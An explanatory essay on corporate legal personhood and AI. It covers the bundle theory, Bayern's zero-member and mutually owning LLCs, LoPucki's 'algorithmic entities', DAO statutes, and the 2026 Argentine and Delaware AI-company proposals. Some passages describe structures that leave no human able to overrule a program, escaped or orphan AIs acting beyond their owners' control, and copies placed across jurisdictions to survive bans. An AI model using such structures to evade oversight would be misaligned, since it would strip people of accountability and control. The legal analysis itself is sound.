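# Corporate legal personhood as a model for the legal status of AI

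## What a legal person is and what incorporation provides

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties in its own name. Every human being is one, called a natural person. Companies, universities, towns and states are artificial persons, which are legal persons that exist because law created them. They own property, sign contracts and go to court under their own names, although someone always has to act on their behalf.

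AI agents have made that last condition look less fixed. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying, contracting or writing code, over many steps without a person approving each one. If such a system can do what a company's officers do, company law may already have a role for it, either as a company's manager or as a legal person in its own right. In 2026 proposals for companies run by AI appeared in Argentina and in Delaware, the US state whose law governs many of the largest American companies. Whether the company is a good model for AI depends on what the law grants when it makes something a legal person, and why.

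### A bundle that the law can grant in part

People often treat legal personhood as a single status that an entity either has or lacks. Kurki (2023), in *Legal Personhood*, calls the scholarly version of this the Orthodox View, on which a legal person is anything that holds, or can hold, rights or duties, and everything else is a thing. The definition fits some cases badly. Animal-welfare laws protect animals in ways that look much like rights, and enslaved people in the antebellum United States could appeal criminal convictions, yet lawyers have typically classed neither as persons.

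Kurki's alternative, the Bundle Theory, treats personhood much as lawyers treat ownership, as a cluster of separate entitlements and burdens that need not all be present. The passive ones include protection of life and body, the capacity to own property, immunity from being owned, and standing in court. The active ones require an ability to act, and include the power to make contracts without a representative and responsibility for one's own wrongs. Kurki concedes that the theory gives personhood a fuzzy border, whereas the Orthodox View draws a fairly clear line.

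A newborn child has the passive half of legal personhood. She can own a house (in many countries directly, elsewhere through a trust), and someone can sue in her name if a stranger injures her. She cannot sign anything, and no court will hold her responsible for anything. Kurki describes the arrangement as a triangle made up of the child, who benefits, a guardian, who administers, and a "legal platform", his term for the set of rights and duties that goes under the child's name. If the house incurs a property tax, the duty belongs to the child's platform and the guardian has to deal with it. The child gains the active powers in stages. Under Finnish law, parents decide a young child's religious affiliation; from 12 the child can block a change, from 15 she can make one with her custodians' written consent, and as an adult she decides alone.

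A company's bundle has nearly the opposite shape. From the day it comes into existence it can contract and sue through its officers. It can never be a spouse or a child, and EU data protection law gives it no rights, as Novelli, Floridi and Sartor, in *AI as Legal Persons*, point out. People can also buy and sell it, which they cannot do with the baby. (American courts have added some constitutional rights, which European companies typically lack.)

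In March 2017 New Zealand passed what Collins and Esterling (2019), in *Fluid Personality*, describe as the first legislation in the world to declare a river a legal person. The *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* (Parliament of New Zealand, 2017) gives the Whanganui River, under the name Te Awa Tupua, "all the rights, powers, duties, and liabilities of a legal person". The Crown's parts of the riverbed pass to Te Awa Tupua, but existing private property rights stay as they were, and the Act creates no rights in the water or the fish. Te Awa Tupua acts only through two people, one nominated by the iwi (Māori tribes) with interests in the river and the other by a government minister. Kurki thinks it is debatable whether the river is really the legal person here, and a lawyer could also analyse a law of this kind as something other than personhood for the river itself.

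An AI agent would need a different form of legal personhood again. A baby can benefit from rights but cannot use them, whereas a capable AI agent could sign contracts and sue, though it remains unsettled whether anything is good or bad for it. Novelli and colleagues consider what would follow from giving an AI system an existing legal status. With the status of a minor, it would be protected against harm but unable to contract on its own, while with the status of a company, it could contract and sue but would have few protections. A position for or against "AI personhood" is therefore unclear until it is tied to particular rights and duties.

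### What incorporation gives a pizza shop

Open Casebook's corporations textbook explains the company using a local pizza place, Mike's Pizza. A company called XYZ Corp. probably rents the shop, employs the staff and owns the oven, with Mike as its only shareholder, only director and chief executive, though customers suppose that Mike owns the business himself. He could have run the same shop without the company, but it gives him four things.

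Incorporation first gives a business separate personality. The landlord, the staff and the card processor all deal with one named party, which they can sue and which can sue them. If Mike sells the business, the buyer takes his shares, and the company keeps the lease and the oven. This protects the business, and those who deal with it, from upheaval among its owners. When Steve Jobs died, the only legal consequence for Apple was that its board had to appoint a new chief executive. If he had owned the business directly, all of it would have gone into his estate.

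Entity shielding protects a company's assets from its owners' personal creditors. Suppose Mike also runs a construction business, and it fails owing money. Its unpaid suppliers can take his shares in XYZ Corp., but not the company's pizza oven. This protects the pizza shop's creditors, and any co-owners, from Mike's personal creditors. A bank lending to the shop can assess the shop's finances without also assessing the construction business.

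Limited liability is the rule that a company's owners lose no more than they put in, whatever the company owes. It protects Mike from XYZ Corp.'s creditors, but not completely. Banks often make an owner like Mike personally guarantee the company's loan, and in some cases a court will set the rule aside and make owners pay the company's debts, a step called veil piercing. The textbook treats limited liability for accidents as controversial because a customer who bites on a piece of glass, unlike a bank, had no chance to bargain over who carries the risk.

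Delegated management matters little while Mike fills every post himself, but it matters a great deal once he has fifty investors. Shareholders elect a board, the board appoints officers, and only the board and those officers can commit the company. This protects the business from individual shareholders, who cannot sign contracts for it, run its kitchen or withdraw their share of its assets. It also exposes shareholders to managers whose interests may differ from theirs. *Foundations of Corporate Law* (Armour, Hansmann and colleagues, 2017) lists this conflict as one of three that most of corporate law exists to contain. The others are between controlling shareholders and the rest, and between shareholders and the company's creditors and employees. The book also includes transferable shares and ownership by investors among the company's core features, though an AI-run company might have no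 investors.

Limited liability is the best known of these rules, but in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law*, Hansmann and Kraakman (2000) argue that it is of secondary importance and that entity shielding (they say "affirmative asset partitioning") is the only feature that the law alone can supply. Mike could get limited liability by contract if each lender agreed to claim only against the shop's assets, and he could write the managers' duties into their employment contracts. But no agreement between the shop's owners and its lenders can bind the builders' merchants, who are not party to it. *Organizational Law as Commitment Device* (2017) credits this theory with "unrivaled supremacy" among business law scholars. History gives it some support. California made shareholders liable in proportion to their holdings until 1931, and American Express had unlimited shareholder liability until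 1965; according to Open Casebook, shareholders seem to have been largely indifferent to the change in both cases. The argument is weaker for accidents, because by "creditors" Hansmann and Kraakman mean people who are owed a contractual obligation, and the customer with the broken tooth cannot negotiate in advance with every restaurant in town.

Their account also implies that a firm needs two things before anyone will trade with it: someone with clear authority to commit it to contracts, and a pool of assets that creditors can seize if it defaults. A human sole trader meets both conditions only because the law lets individuals bind themselves and lets creditors seize what those individuals own. An AI agent might well meet the first condition, but it owns nothing, so it can't meet the second until the law either lets it hold assets or puts it in charge of a company that does.

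### From Roman towns to a London bootmaker

The earliest corporations were not businesses. Roman cities could own property and make contracts in their own names. In the Middle Ages monks could not own property, so the monastery had to, and Pope Innocent IV declared such bodies to be fictional persons. (One consequence was that nobody could excommunicate them.)

Commercial corporations came later. The English East India Company, founded in 1600, and its Dutch counterpart, founded in 1602, pooled many investors' money in a joint stock. Kurki reports that scholars still disagree about whether those investors had limited liability; some say the rule emerged in the 1850s or even the 1930s. Incorporation in this period required a special charter from a king or legislature, and the English company grew so powerful that Parliament had to restrain it. Most other joint businesses were partnerships,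 in which every partner is by default liable for all the debts. Scherer (2016) explains in *Digital Analogues (Part 2)* that this liability came to limit growth, because investors who could lose everything wanted a great deal of control. Firms therefore had few owners and could not raise the capital that colonial trade and industry needed.

In the nineteenth century legislatures made incorporation, previously granted as a favour, available to anyone who completed the paperwork. Britain allowed incorporation by simple registration in 1844 and added limited liability in 1855. The consequences became clear in *Salomon v Salomon* (1897). Aron Salomon, a London bootmaker, sold his business to a new company. The statute required seven shareholders, so his wife and five of his children took one share each and he took the other 20,001. When the company failed, its liquidator argued that it was Salomon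 under another name and that he should pay its debts. The House of Lords held that the company was a separate person, responsible for its own debts, because the statute did not require the shareholders to be independent or have much at stake. Salomon had also lent the company money against its assets, and that secured debt ranked ahead of the ordinary creditors' claims.

The case settled that courts will ask whether the founders met the formal requirements, not how many people are really behind the company. Because courts do not check that the seven shareholders are genuine, they have no obvious way of noticing when a company has no genuine shareholders at all.

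### Three theories of what a company is

Lawyers have argued since at least the nineteenth century about what a corporation is. Kurki sets out the usual three answers. None was developed with AI in mind, but each suggests a different response to a non-human applicant for legal personhood.

According to the grant theory, the state creates a company, which has only the rights the state has explicitly given it. An AI system's characteristics would then neither entitle it to personhood nor disqualify it, and it would be a person if a legislature found that useful. Kurki quotes David Gunkel and Jordan Wales, who argue that an AI system needs only the decision of some legal authority to become a legal person. Kurki thinks there must be some limits, because nobody could say what it would mean for a legislature to confer personhood on a particular sip of coffee he once took. He limits personhood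 roughly to sentient beings and organised groups, with AI systems as a possible third case.

The association theory gives the least support to legal personhood for AI. On this theory, a company is a group of people, and its interests are theirs. A company with human shareholders and an AI manager fits the theory because it still has human members. A company with no members, or an AI system by itself, has nobody from whom its rights could derive.

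On the real-entity theory, organised groups exist and act before they have legal status, and incorporation recognises them. Whether an entity qualifies for legal personhood therefore depends on facts about that entity. If an AI system has agency of its own, it could claim recognition on grounds similar to a company's. However, the theory was made for groups, whose agency comes from the way their members organise themselves, so extending it to software requires a further argument.

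Avi-Yonah, in *The Cyclical Transformations of the Corporate Form*, finds that from Roman times onward all three theories returned whenever the role of the corporation changed, and that the real-entity theory won each time. These disputes were about bodies made up of people, so that record may not support personhood for AI. It is also doubtful how much depends on the choice of theory. Kurki notes that one can hold that companies really exist as collectives and still determine their constitutional rights by looking at their shareholders. Hansmann and Kraakman regard the debate as tangential to what company law does.

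Novelli and colleagues retell a parable about legal persons from a 1908 book by the jurist Gustav Schwarz. Ancient philosophers wake to see an electric streetcar. One insists that a fictitious horse must be pulling it, and another that the streetcar company is an organism whose will moves it. Later versions add a philosopher who asks how human beings control the new force, and for what purpose. Judging by how companies developed, his question was the better one.

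### Three proposals that share a name

"Legal status for AI" covers at least three arrangements, and arguments for one regularly turn up in support of another.

| Proposal | Who makes the decisions | Who owns the company | Who holds the rights and owes the debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI manages a company that people own | An AI agent, which the owners can replace | Human shareholders or members | The company |
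| An AI runs a company that no one owns | An AI agent | No one | The company |
| The AI system is itself the legal person | The AI system | There is no company | The AI system |

The first two are AI-run companies, in which an AI agent makes the decisions but the company is the legal person. Only the third is AI personhood, in which the AI system itself holds the rights.

In the first arrangement, Mike keeps his shares and gives the chief executive's job to an AI agent. As in an ordinary corporation, human owners still collect the profits, stand to lose what they invested, and can dismiss the manager. A given statute may or may not allow a machine to hold that job.

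Charitable trusts and nonprofit corporations have no owners in the full sense, and universities and monasteries have taken corporate form for nearly a millennium. Hansmann and Kraakman observe that in most US states founders can set up a nonprofit in which neither donors nor beneficiaries may vote or sue the managers, who appoint their own successors and are no one's agents. When a firm has few assets to offer creditors, its managers or owners can still face the threat of prosecution or public disgrace, though Hansmann and Kraakman call these poor substitutes for assets. An ownerless company run by an AI agent has no owner to threaten, and it is unclear what prosecution or disgrace would mean for the AI.

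Kurki's idea of a legal platform helps distinguish the third arrangement, AI personhood, from an AI-run company. In an AI-run company, the platform belongs to the company, and the AI agent administers it roughly as a guardian administers a child's. The platform remains even if the agent is replaced. With AI personhood, the platform attaches to the AI system itself. Kurki identifies three respects in which this status can vary: how far the AI's assets and debts are distinct from anyone else's, how far it can make binding transactions that no one may cancel, and how far it, rather than someone else, is responsible for harm. For example, a legislature could give an AI system its own account but let a human supervisor void its contracts and make its operator liable for any damage.

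Separating the three arrangements makes it easier to see which one a piece of evidence bears on. If companies behave tolerably because shareholders watch the managers, that supports the first arrangement and, if anything, counts against the second. If AI systems can suffer, that bears on the third but is no reason to let one run a business.

### Whose purposes the rights serve

Companies got their rights because the rights were useful to people. According to Scherer, companies were allowed to contract and own property in order to encourage investment and make large transactions easier. Open Casebook similarly treats calling a company a separate person as a convenient summary of policy choices, which need their own justification. Kurki, borrowing a distinction from the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, calls reasons based on usefulness instrumental. An intrinsic reason would be that the entity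 deserves legal personhood for its own sake.

Much of the legal writing on AI personhood gives instrumental reasons for it, and Scherer's argument is an example. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm from a defective product even if it was not negligent. An AI system that keeps learning after the sale will do things its maker could not foresee, so makers have an incentive to restrict the learning. Scherer suggests that separate legal existence for the AI, with a cap on what designers and owners must pay, might one day remove that obstacle as incorporation removed an earlier one. His premise that courts would apply ordinary product liability rests, as he says, on conversations with other lawyers. The argument concerns what designers, owners and users stand to gain, not the welfare of the AI system, and a legislature that later found the cap too costly could repeal it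 without wronging the system.

Corporate personhood offers no precedent for a legal status based on an AI system's own interests, because registering a company has never required showing that it can suffer. Kurki largely follows the legal philosopher Neil MacCormick, who holds that a legal person must be able to have interests and suffer harm. Whether any AI system meets that condition is partly an empirical question and partly a question of how demanding the condition should be. Novelli and colleagues remark that some AI systems are arguably already sentient if sentience only means reacting suitably to unwanted inputs. The answer may change under a more demanding definition, and there is no uncontroversial criterion for choosing between the two.

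The bundle would also contain different rights. For a robot with a claim of this kind, Kurki suggests rights that protect its physical integrity and self-determination. Company law gives companies no equivalent rights, and shareholders with half the votes can generally dissolve a company without its consent.

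## How far existing company law already lets AI run a company

An AI-run company with no owner may need no new law. In 1986 the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a widget maker, Personless Corporation, that buys back all its own shares, dismisses its staff and leaves every decision to computers. *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) retells the story, in which very little changes legally. The company can still enforce its contracts and must still perform them, and it still supports political candidates who suit its business.

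Lawyers could treat an AI-run company as a thought experiment until *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) argued that a founder could create something close to one with ordinary paperwork. The paper relies on the limited liability company (LLC), a US business form whose owners (its "members") set most of its internal rules in a private contract, the operating agreement. This agreement also determines most of the LLC's structure, whereas a corporation comes with shareholders and a board.

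### Four steps and a vending machine

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the construction in four steps:

1. The founder registers an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it will "take actions as determined by an autonomous system".
3. The founder transfers to the LLC any hardware and intellectual property that the system depends on.
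4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.

The argument rests mostly on its second step. Contracts often depend on facts that neither party controls, as when a rent follows an inflation index. Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, extends this to software, arguing that an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to any state of a program that people can observe. This does not require anyone to decide whether the program is intelligent or a person.

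Bayern's example is a network of vending machines. A program detects that a machine is empty, pays a contractor in Bitcoin to refill it, and checks that the job is done. The LLC owns the machines and owes the contractor. Fairly simple software could manage this, but a lawsuit would be harder, because a company that fails to respond to one loses by default. Bayern suggests hiring a lawyer in advance with authority only to defend the company. He argues that an open-ended agreement to defer to software is not too vague to enforce, because courts enforce much vaguer agreements and the drafter can always add detail.

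Bayern describes the result as giving software the practical capabilities of a legal person. The rights still belong to the LLC, so this is an AI-run company rather than AI personhood. The state can regulate, sue or dissolve the LLC like any other, but nobody inside it has the power to overrule the program.

### Ninety days without a member

The main dispute is over the fourth step. Companies sometimes lose their last member by accident. Bayern gives the example of a family LLC whose surviving parent dies, where the operating agreement gives the children thirty days to decide whether to become members. During that time, the company may have no members.

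The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute that several states have adopted, lets an LLC exist temporarily without members. The LLC dissolves after "the passage of 90 consecutive days during which the company has no members". Whether it can last longer without members depends on whether its operating agreement can override that rule. The 90-day rule is not on the act's list of rules that an operating agreement may not change. Bayern points out that, according to a comment on the 2013 version, all the dissolution rules are defaults that an agreement can change, except those for dissolution by a court or by the state's administrators. A founder could apparently write an agreement that lets the company continue indefinitely without members.

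State statutes differ on how long an LLC can go without members. New York's dissolves an LLC "at any time there are no members", but makes an exception for 180 days "or such other period" as the operating agreement provides. Bayern (2019) relies on this wording in a post for Oxford's law faculty blog. Virginia's statute sets no default time limit.

Matthew Scherer has suggested a separate legal status for AI, but in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) he argues that LLC law does not already provide one. New York defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", so in his view an LLC without members is no longer an LLC. He also points out that the statutes are written throughout for companies run by members or managers. Even if a literal reading gave AI this status, he expects courts to reject the result as absurd.

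Bayern answers each textual point. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and the dissolution clause is such a context because it provides for companies that temporarily have no members. The uniform act defines a member-managed LLC as any LLC that is not manager-managed, so every LLC automatically meets the requirement to be one or the other. The act also lets founders register an LLC before it has any members, so that lawyers can keep "shelf" companies ready for clients. A dissolved company still exists legally while someone winds up its affairs, sometimes for years.

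Bayern has the stronger argument on the text of the uniform act, mainly because of the comment about default rules. But the text leaves open how far a court would let a founder take that argument. Legislatures wrote these clauses for shelf companies and for gaps between members, and Bayern concedes that people use memberless companies today for more limited purposes than his. A judge could accept an operating agreement that extends the 90 days to 200 and still reject one that extends them indefinitely. That rejection would be easier to justify in New York, where dissolution is the default.

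He cites no ruling on a memberless LLC run by software, and his account of what judges would do is a prediction. (Scholars writing for Technical.ly nonetheless present the zero-member LLC as something that some states already allow.)

Part of that prediction concerns how a case would arise. Suppose a robot causes its LLC to buy a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the LLC. It is unclear what they could sue for, what dissolving the LLC would put right, or whether the seller should get the house back and keep the money. Bayern concludes that courts would have little reason to intervene. The example shows why a court would hesitate to unwind past deals, but a court could let the sale stand and still order the LLC to wind up. An unpaid creditor would also have a much stronger grievance than the neighbours.

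### Two companies that own each other

A founder who doesn't want to depend on any of this can register two LLCs with identical operating agreements that defer to the same program. The founder then makes each LLC a member of the other and withdraws from both. Each LLC still has one member, because the other LLC is a legal person, so the 90-day period without members never begins.

This version has much better support than the memberless one. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki 2018) calls Bayern's memberless reading "questionable" under both the uniform act and New York's statute, but accepts that the pair of LLCs would work. By Bayern's account, Scherer appears to accept that nothing would stop it in practice. Delaware corporate law restricts something similar by barring a majority-owned subsidiary from voting its parent's shares, because directors could otherwise use those votes to keep themselves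 in office. LLC statutes typically have no such rule, and under Bayern's scheme neither LLC ever needs to vote.

People can also remain members of the company without any practical power to change how it is run. Bayern imagines paying 1,000 strangers a token sum to join an LLC whose rules require 990 of them to agree to any change, then paying twenty of them to promise to vote no. More simply, four enthusiasts could require their own unanimous consent before anyone interferes with the program. The program's independence would be less secure if a founder stayed on as sole member, since by default a sole member can rewrite the operating agreement and take the money.

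These examples are the best argument against treating companies with no members differently from companies with members. A court that struck down the memberless company would have to explain why a thousand powerless members make a difference. It could answer that members can usually ask a court to dissolve a deadlocked company, and that a court can find and question human members. But judges rarely grant dissolution for deadlock, and the founder could have the members sign away the right to ask for it.

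### An experiment with a Delaware corporation

Delaware's Secretary of State has chartered a corporation with no board, although Bayern thought that AI could not run a corporation because corporate boards must consist of human beings. LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, noticed that Delaware's statute puts a board in charge "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or in the company's own certificate of incorporation. To test this, he registered BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate provides that it has no board and that BA 230 LLC manages it instead.

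*Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, an article in the *Northwestern University Law Review*, takes the opposite view, that under current law corporate managers must be natural persons and only other kinds of firm may have legal persons in charge. The wording of Delaware law supports LoPucki, as does a real charter that an official accepted for filing, although that acceptance does not mean a court would uphold it. On either view, the AI cannot hold the post itself because it is not a legal person. It needs an LLC to hold the post and follow its output.

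### Why one permissive state may be enough

LoPucki calls a company an "algorithmic entity" if an algorithm makes its decisions without human participation. He thinks nobody should create one, whereas Bayern favours letting people experiment. LoPucki worries that governments will be unable to stop such companies, for reasons that have little to do with AI.

A company can register anywhere, regardless of where it operates, and then do business almost anywhere else. The law of the place where it registered still governs its internal affairs, including who may run it. Governments charge for registration, and some depend on the income, which made up 27 per cent of Delaware's budget in 2004. These rules let them compete for registrations by demanding less of companies. Many scholars think this competition produces better company law, but LoPucki argues that it leads to no meaningful regulation,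 because companies do not want regulation and can choose their regulator.

Software would exploit these rules better than people can. Delaware will form a company within an hour for an extra fee, and copying a program costs almost nothing. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions, each with a 90 per cent chance of banning algorithmic entities. If an entity placed a copy of itself in each, one copy would survive on average. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance of at least one survivor would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, and with fifty jurisdictions above 99 per cent. Legislatures copy one another, and a federal law would cover every US state at once, so real bans would not be independent. These figures are therefore too high, but they show why a state-by-state ban would work badly.

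Enforcement would also require knowing which companies have no human in control. When LoPucki wrote, most US states did not ask who owned a company when they registered it, and a bill to make controllers identify themselves had been before Congress for nine years. Disclosure rules can change, so this part of his argument, unlike the rest, needs checking against current law.

Bayern agrees about the mechanism but not about the danger. He thinks only a fundamental overhaul of business law could now prevent autonomous entities. He sees few drawbacks in allowing them, because a program with one willing person or company to act for it can already do nearly everything an algorithmic entity could.

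LoPucki replies that the willing person is a safeguard. Almost anyone would refuse to go past some point, and the police can threaten a person with prison. Copying a company that a person controls means either recruiting more people or using the same one, and using the same one gives courts a reason to treat all the copies as a single business. He adds that a company gives a program a lawful identity, which it could not otherwise have. A program that extorted bitcoin could not use the proceeds to rent an office or open a bank account unless it faked a human identity, which someone might expose. With an LLC, it could do both in the company's name.

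His argument is stronger on who may run a company than on what the company may do. The law of the place of registration decides who may run it, but a delivery drone that hits a car in Ohio is subject to Ohio's negligence rules wherever its owner registered. Other states could also stop deferring to that law on internal affairs. Several states have passed laws denying personhood to AI, but these probably would not apply to such arrangements, because the legal person in them is an LLC.

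### What the DAO statutes permit

Some legislatures have deliberately, though only partly, allowed software to run companies, but they had decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) in mind rather than AI. A DAO is run partly or wholly by rules written in blockchain code. Programs called smart contracts carry out those rules, and participants typically vote with digital tokens.

A Vermont statute lets an LLC provide for its governance "in whole or in part, through blockchain technology". Reyes writes that a Wyoming law approved in July 2021 clarified that "algorithmically managed" businesses can form LLCs, and Tennessee did much the same in August 2022 for organisations run solely by smart contracts. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) must identify itself as a DAO in its articles of organisation to be an LLC in Wyoming, according to Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores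 Law in the Age of AI* (2025). In 2024 Wyoming added a form for nonprofit DAOs, the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association, which also gives members legal protection.

These laws support the second step of Bayern's construction because they allow code to govern a company. They help much less with the fourth, since a DAO is usually a group of people who have pooled their assets. Most DAOs also run on what Reyes calls very passive smart contracts, which carry out fixed instructions without exercising judgment.

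The clinic at Brooklyn Law School has explored whether an AI could be a DAO's managing member or hold a membership interest. An AI that is not a legal person would seem unable to do either, because members are persons. But it might not need to be a member. The forum post *legal personhood corporate ownership and formation* notes that where tokens carry the votes, an AI able to hold tokens can take part in governing the company.

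### A DAO with no legal form

Many people have launched DAOs without registering them, and the law may then treat a DAO as a type of business that they did not choose. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* reports that in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023) a federal court in California found that a DAO could be treated as a general partnership. A general partnership needs no registration. Under the uniform partnership act, it exists when "two or more persons" carry on a business for profit as co-owners, and the partners do not have limited liability. If a court decided that holding a few tokens and voting them twice made someone a co-owner, that person could owe far more than the tokens were worth. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has cited the case in support of his government's bill for companies run by AI.

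A partnership needs at least two persons, so a program with no human co-owners could not be one. Bayern suggests that courts would then look for whoever started it. A designer who released an unreasonably dangerous system could be liable for negligence, as could people who kept it running. If a court could seize the cryptographic keys to the program's money, Bayern sees no reason why a victim should not sue the program directly.

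Putting the program in an LLC would not necessarily help the designer, since an LLC does not protect people from liability for their own negligence. LoPucki is less sure that the designer would be held liable. He lists avoiding liability as one reason to launch an algorithmic entity, because prosecutors might be unable to prove that someone who only told it to make money intended the crime it later committed.

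### Reyes's three classes of business

Under Bayern's constructions, an LLC with no people in it has the same rights as any other LLC. Reyes, a law professor at Southern Methodist University, thinks those rights should depend on what the software does in the business and how people are involved.

| Class | What the software does | Legal status Reyes suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional Plus | Serves as a tool in an ordinary company | "Restricted personhood": the rights companies have now |
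| Distributed Business Entity | Coordinates and rewards workers, replacing some of the management | "Full personhood": the people directing it keep as many of their own rights as possible |
| Autonomous Entity | Runs the business almost entirely, perhaps with no human owner | "Limited personhood": others can sue it and it can buy insurance, with no further rights |

Reyes gives the middle class of businesses the most rights because, in her view, they let individuals take part in running them in ways that a hierarchy does not, so limiting the businesses' rights would limit those individuals' rights. An Autonomous Entity has no such people behind it, and its legal status exists to protect everyone who deals with it. Reyes thinks only a "rare few" organisations come close to being Autonomous Entities today.

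Her third status is better suited to protecting outsiders than an ordinary LLC is, but it probably includes too few rights to work as described. An entity has to pay its insurance premiums, so it needs at least the right to hold money. It also needs the right to make binding contracts, because customers are unlikely to pay an entity that cannot legally commit to delivering anything. Adding those rights makes it much more like an ordinary company, though without political speech and other constitutional rights.

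Reyes's categories would also apply only if a founder chose them. Because operating agreements are private, an Autonomous Entity could register as an ordinary LLC and get all the rights of one without disclosing what runs it. To make the categories effective, a legislature would have to identify these companies and stop them from registering elsewhere.

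## The case for a company form designed for AI

A company set up using Bayern's method looks like any other LLC from the outside. Supporters of a special company form for AI see this as a reason to create such a form. They expect AI agents to trade regardless of what legislatures decide, and would prefer that the agents do so through companies that a court can find.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, make this argument for Delaware. John Nay heads Norm Ai, a company that builds laws and regulations into AI systems, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. They think a ban would fail. If autonomous commerce has no legal way to operate in the United States, they expect it to move offshore and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach.

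A registered company would help most when a deal goes wrong. Suppose an AI agent orders $40,000 of packaging and never pays. The supplier has to find someone to sue, prove what the agent agreed to, show that the defendant must answer for it, and collect the money. If the agent works from a rented server under an invented trading name, the supplier may not find anyone to sue. A company has a registered name, an address for court papers and its own assets, and the law can require it to keep records. In Hansmann and Kraakman's terms, it offers clear authority and assets to seize.

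The case is strongest for AI agents that no owner controls. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, borrows two examples from researchers at Google DeepMind: an "escaped" AI that acts beyond its owner's control, and an "orphan" AI whose owner has disappeared. A supplier gains little from a right to sue an owner who has vanished, whereas a company formed beforehand would still exist, with whatever money it held. But someone has to form that company, and people who lose or abandon their agents are probably not the most likely to have done so.

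Patrick Callahan, who chairs the Delaware subcommittee working on the proposal, told a meeting in June 2026 that Morgan Stanley was giving AI agents access to stock-trading platforms, and that no clear party is accountable when such agents go wrong, Spotlight Delaware reports. But Morgan Stanley is itself an identifiable defendant with the money to pay damages, so the example does not show that people who trade with agents have no one to sue. A legislature could also provide a defendant without creating a new kind of company. The legal scholar Noam Kolt, whose proposal Brensing discusses, would require developers, operators and users to keep a responsible human identifiable at every stage. Brensing replies that naming a human achieves little once no human really directs the agent. The need for a new form therefore depends on how many agents work without an identifiable owner, and neither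 Callahan nor Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez give a figure.

### Milei's article and Argentina's companies bill

In late May 2026 President Javier Milei's government sent Argentina's Congress a bill to replace the country's 1972 general companies law. On 4 June Milei published an article in the *Financial Times* titled "Argentina invites AI to break free". Some press accounts treat the article and the bill as a single proposal.

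The Buenos Aires Times' *Milei defends unregulated AI push after warning from historian Yuval Noah Harari* (2026) reports that Milei's article announced plans for legislation on "non-human corporations", which AI agents and robots would operate. It describes the bill separately, as providing for DAOs and for "automated companies", which could run entirely on algorithms or AI systems without human employees. A company with no employees can still have shareholders, so an automated company need not be without owners. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) instead reports that the bill itself includes non-human corporations and that human shareholders would be optional.

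If the Buenos Aires newspaper is right, the non-human corporation is so far only a presidential promise, and the text before Congress is less radical. The difference matters because an ownerless company would have no shareholders to replace a bad manager.

Even the bill's most autonomous form of company would need several people. The Next Web, drawing on legal analyses of the draft, reports that a company modelled on a DAO would need a human legal representative for any act that requires a person's signature. It would also need a human promoter (roughly, a founder) with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation, and a human compliance officer wherever anti-money-laundering rules apply. More generally, a director who configures or supervises an AI system would remain answerable for what it does.

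The promoter's liability may not last. Suppose the company leases servers on its first day and injures a customer three years later. The promoter would presumably be liable for the lease, but liability for obligations "at formation" would not obviously extend to the injury, and by then the promoter might have no say in what the company does. If the company has a director who still supervises the AI, that director could be a more useful defendant.

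The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects that such companies would give AI dangerous access to financial and political systems. Milei replies that a defined legal category would make them easier to regulate. The Next Web reported on 3 July 2026 that it was still uncertain whether Congress would pass the bill.

### Who wrote the Delaware draft

Delaware's proposal grew out of a joint resolution that the governor, Matt Meyer, signed on 23 July 2025. The resolution directed the state's AI Commission to work with the Secretary of State on a regulatory sandbox (BillSponsor, *Delaware House Joint Resolution 7*, 2025). A sandbox is a supervised trial in which a government relaxes some rules for selected businesses. The commission gave the work to Callahan's subcommittee, which planned to turn ideas from a group formed by Patibanda-Sanchez into legislation (Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission,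 2025). The principal drafter was John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer at the Wilmington firm Richards, Layton & Finger.

The proposal's backers also stand to gain from it. More than two million companies have their legal home in Delaware, and they pay the state over $2 billion a year in taxes and fees, about a third of its revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told the June meeting that a new entity form would be "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues". In April the investor Mark Cuban had called for a state to let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a stablecoin (a digital currency designed to hold a steady value), and Meyer replied "On it!" with a link to the sandbox project.

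Norm Ai leads a public-private partnership with the state to develop the framework for industry engagement (Norm Ai, 2026). It supplies legal compliance software, so it would be well placed to sell to the resulting companies. The Department of State declined to tell WHYY whether it pays Norm Ai or what agreements exist between them (*‘Not putting brakes on’*). Zeberkiewicz's firm would presumably advise clients on any new statute, but it points out that practising lawyers have long helped to write Delaware's company laws and that the legislature makes the decisions.

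These interests are a reason to compare the sponsors' descriptions of the proposal with its text, although they do not make the proposal wrong. The descriptions differ from the text in several places.

### One owner and an AI manager

The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, dated 2 June 2026, would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC). For now, an AIC could operate only inside the sandbox.

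Each AIC has exactly one owner, its member. The company chapter allows the member to be an individual or a Delaware business entity. But only an entity can apply to the sandbox, and the sandbox chapter's definition of "entity" excludes individuals. So during the trial, another legal entity would own every AIC. A lone founder would first have to form an entity, such as an LLC, and apply through it.

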